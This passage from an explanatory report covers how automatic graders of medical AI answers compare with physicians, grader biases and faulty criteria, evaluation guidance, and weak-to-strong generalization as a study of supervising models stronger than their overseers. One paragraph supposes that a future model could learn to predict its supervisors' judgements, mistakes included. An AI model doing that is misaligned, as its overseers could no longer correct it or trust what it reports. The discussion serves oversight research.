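All nine set-ups had a higher F1 than the physicians, but the comparison is unfair to the physicians because it measures the graders against settled verdicts and each physician against another person who also makes mistakes. The two physicians disagreed on 24.4% of verdicts. If every disagreement was a mistake by one of them, and their mistakes were independent, each was right on about 86% of verdicts. The best grader, with a kappa of 0.70, was right on roughly 85%, so it was probably about as good as one physician.

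*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes a fairer comparison. Its grader had a kappa of 0.86 against the majority of three physicians. It also compared each physician with a reference based on the other two, with a fourth physician settling their disagreements, and the average kappa was 0.81. This is better evidence that a grader can match physicians, but it covers only one model's answers. Physicians agreed least about whether an answer applied medical evidence correctly.

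A tester cannot assume that a grader validated on one task will work on the next. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), no unmodified model matched the agreement between physicians on all five tasks. On one set of cases, Claude was the harshest of three commercial graders, giving an average score of 71% where physicians gave 88%, but on another it was the most lenient. GPT-5 scored a third set 15 points lower than physicians did. Adjusting a grader's scores by a fixed amount would not correct errors like these.

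Borgohain and Mariathas investigated why physicians disagreed. Differences in strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians would hardly help. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test questions might improve the labels, but only slightly, because this factor explained only about 3% of the variation. Disagreement was also higher than average, at 25.8%, on whether an answer dealt properly with a possible emergency, where reliable verdicts matter most for a safety test.

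### Position, length and the grader's own family

Some of a grader's mistakes follow a pattern, and testers can look for these by changing something that should not matter. The researchers who introduced MT-Bench in 2023 did this with the graders of the time:

| Possible preference | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Show two similar answers in both orders | GPT-4 kept to its verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24% |
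| Length | Pad an answer by repeating its list in other words | The padding misled GPT-4 in 9% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 in 91% |
| Own answers | Compare the grader's verdicts with people's | GPT-4 and Claude-v1 seemed to favour their own answers, but there were too few data to be sure |

Those models are long obsolete, but the tests still work on new ones. Answer order can still bias a grader. The Llama grader, for example, tended to prefer whichever answer came second.

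HealthBench avoids the position problem because its grader sees one answer at a time. Length can still affect the score, even if the grader makes no mistakes, because a longer answer has more chances to meet criteria with positive points. Hisada and colleagues found that a newer Japanese model scored much lower on completeness than an older one that reasons before answering, and they link this to the newer model's shorter answers. A patient may prefer the short answer, so testers should report length next to the score.

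Bias towards the grader's own model family is harder to rule out. Hisada and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B as their main grader, although it was also one of the 18 models they graded. They repeated part of the grading with a Google model, whose verdicts matched 86% of the main grader's and gave the same average effect of adapting the criteria. But the Google model was also among the 18, and an average over several models can hide each grader's leniency towards its own answers. Comparing both graders' verdicts with physicians' separately for each model's answers would show whether either grader has this bias.

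Automatic graders are also inconsistent. When Hisada and colleagues had the same answers graded twice on 183 unchanged criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts changed. This matters little for an average over thousands of verdicts, but a decision about a single answer needs repeated grading or human review.

### When the criteria are wrong

Graders and physicians may agree closely even when a criterion is wrong, because both may apply it in the same way. Hisada and colleagues traced over a third of the problems they corrected to the original HealthBench. One criterion took away 8 points for correct first-aid instructions, much as some software tests reject correct programs. In another case, advising a patient to stop a medicine earned 7 points under one criterion and lost 10 under another in the same conversation. *Position* (2026), a critique of medical AI testing, compared the 1,135 criteria of a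 later benchmark, HealthBench Professional, with clinical guidelines. It found that 28 contradicted the guidelines and 67 had no basis in them.

A criterion that is right in one country can also be wrong in another. One criterion for a conversation about chest pain from Brazil required answers to give the Brazilian emergency numbers. After machine translation into Japanese, none of 54 answers met it. When physicians replaced the numbers with 119, Japan's emergency number, 48 of the 54 answers met the criterion, and one answer's total score rose from 51% to 84%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at the ranking would have missed the mistake.

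Criteria also cover only the errors their writers thought of. Agnoli and colleagues found that when a physician had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of Google's summaries contained it. An equally harmful claim that nobody had listed would not have lowered a summary's score. People have to read some answers without a checklist to find such claims.

### What guidance and practitioners recommend

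In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models, and invited comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's practices as preliminary and voluntary. They cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST accepts that such tests cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

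In July, NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies whose members are nine countries and the EU, built on this draft. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators check automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample. It suggests using several graders or sets of criteria where one may be unreliable, and correcting the results with prediction-powered inference. It also advises evaluators to adjust their prompts on questions not used for the final score and to keep records of the grader's verdicts. It does not specify how much agreement is enough, which must depend on what the score is for.

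It also warns that automating can lead testers to favour criteria that a machine can easily score. A grader can reliably check whether an answer mentions an emergency number, but may be much worse at judging whether a frightened parent would understand the advice. If testers keep only the criteria on which the grader agrees closely with the human labels, kappa will rise but the test will cover fewer aspects of the answers.

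The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of Singapore's digital regulator, paired 17 organisations that use language models with 16 specialist testing firms. According to its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), most of the firms used both automatic graders and human reviewers. PwC, one of the firms, warned that a grader might favour models from its own family, but had not seen this in its own tests.

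The most common difficulty was finding test data, reported by 13 of the 17 participants. Public benchmarks were rarely useful because they contain no questions about a particular bank's rules or a hospital's records. The hospital in the pilot had past records, but experts had to relabel them before an automatic test could use them. *AI Verify Foundation*, an account by Unique, whose investment research assistant was in the pilot, reports a lack of trusted reference answers and says that small samples weakened the results.

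Most participants tested a few hundred cases. In a guest article in the pilot report, a founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI claims that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. By the calculation used for aircraft landings, 10,000 prompts give a 63% chance of seeing such a failure, and reaching 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts.

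The hospital's software summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up examinations. Its testers relied less on a grader by comparing the facts the software extracted, such as the number of polyps, with an expert's list. They then ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see which recommendation should follow. Ordinary scripts can do both checks. Breaking a free-text answer into parts with known answers takes more preparation, but it keeps the grader's errors out of the parts that matter most.

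### Weak-to-strong generalization

All these methods need somebody who can recognise a good answer. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may not be able to tell whether the code does what they asked or is safe to run. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a project at OpenAI, looked for a way to study this problem before it arises. They let a weak model play the part of the human supervisor, on tasks where the right answers are known but the strong model never sees them in training:

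1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the supervisor.
2. Let the supervisor label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.
4. Test all three against the known answers.

The result is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

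If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied the supervisor would recover none of it.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. Reward modelling, in the last row, means predicting which of several chatbot answers people prefer. Developers use these predictions to train chatbots.

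| Task | Share recovered with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the gap was small | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
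| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Some earlier training without preference labels |

The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. Burns and colleagues think this is because a large model has already learned a lot about the task in its earlier training, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task to do. Rewarding confidence helped because it let the student's predictions differ from labels that were probably wrong. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. No single method worked well on all three kinds of task.

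Larger student models copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. Northcutt and colleagues suspected the opposite about large image models. The difference may depend on how easy the mistakes are to learn.

Later work mostly tries to explain or widen these limits. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that, on images, the share recovered fell steadily as the gap between supervisor and student widened. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived mathematical bounds on the student's errors. These bounds imply that the supervisor must already be fairly accurate, that its probabilities must match how often it is right, and that training the student for too long makes it copy the supervisor's errors. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) keeps the same set-up and formula but uses weak labels only where the strong model seems to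 need them.

### Whether such experiments say anything about harder tasks

The argument for these experiments is that they measure numerically how well a supervision method works. Earlier research on supervising models beyond human ability was mostly theoretical or studied people supervising models they could still judge. With hidden answers, researchers can try a method, see that it recovers, say, 10% of the gap, and try another. This takes few resources and can be done with any pair of models on any task that has labels.

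The objection is that people can already solve all of these tasks, while the method is meant for tasks they cannot solve. Burns and colleagues describe two ways this could make their results too optimistic. Their models were trained on a great deal of human writing about similar tasks, so the right answers may have been easy to draw out. Knowledge beyond the human level would not be in that writing and may be harder to draw out. A future model will also be very good at modelling human judgement, so it could learn to predict what its supervisors would say, including their mistakes. A small language model's errors seem harder to imitate.

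The hidden answers can also help the researchers more than they should. A student's accuracy often rises and then falls as the student starts to copy the supervisor's errors. On language tasks, stopping training at the best moment raised the share recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct labels, so Burns and colleagues do not count this as a valid method. They also checked results against the correct labels many times while developing their other methods, though they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end.

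Testers cannot use the formula on a task that nobody can judge, because they know neither the student's accuracy nor the ceiling. They would have only the supervisor's labels, and scoring against those would count every correction the student made to the supervisor as an error, just as scoring against Llama 3 70B's answer key misranked the best models.

Some tasks lie between these extremes. In cancer screening, the correct answer is known only later, and experts may need weeks to establish whether a long mathematical proof is correct. Researchers can use such tasks to test part of the objection. They can train a model with reliable labels for easy cases only and see how it does on hard ones, or have people without medical training supervise a medical model while physicians' verdicts are hidden. Both designs are closer to the real problem than having a small model supervise a large one, but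 people still eventually know the answers.

The objection therefore applies much more strongly to good results than to bad ones. If ordinary training recovers only a tenth of the gap in predicting which answers people prefer, there is little reason to trust it on tasks where people cannot judge the answers. A method that recovers 80% of the gap on familiar language tasks has passed a test it could have failed, but trusting it on unfamiliar tasks still requires an argument that they resemble the familiar ones, which no labelled data can confirm.
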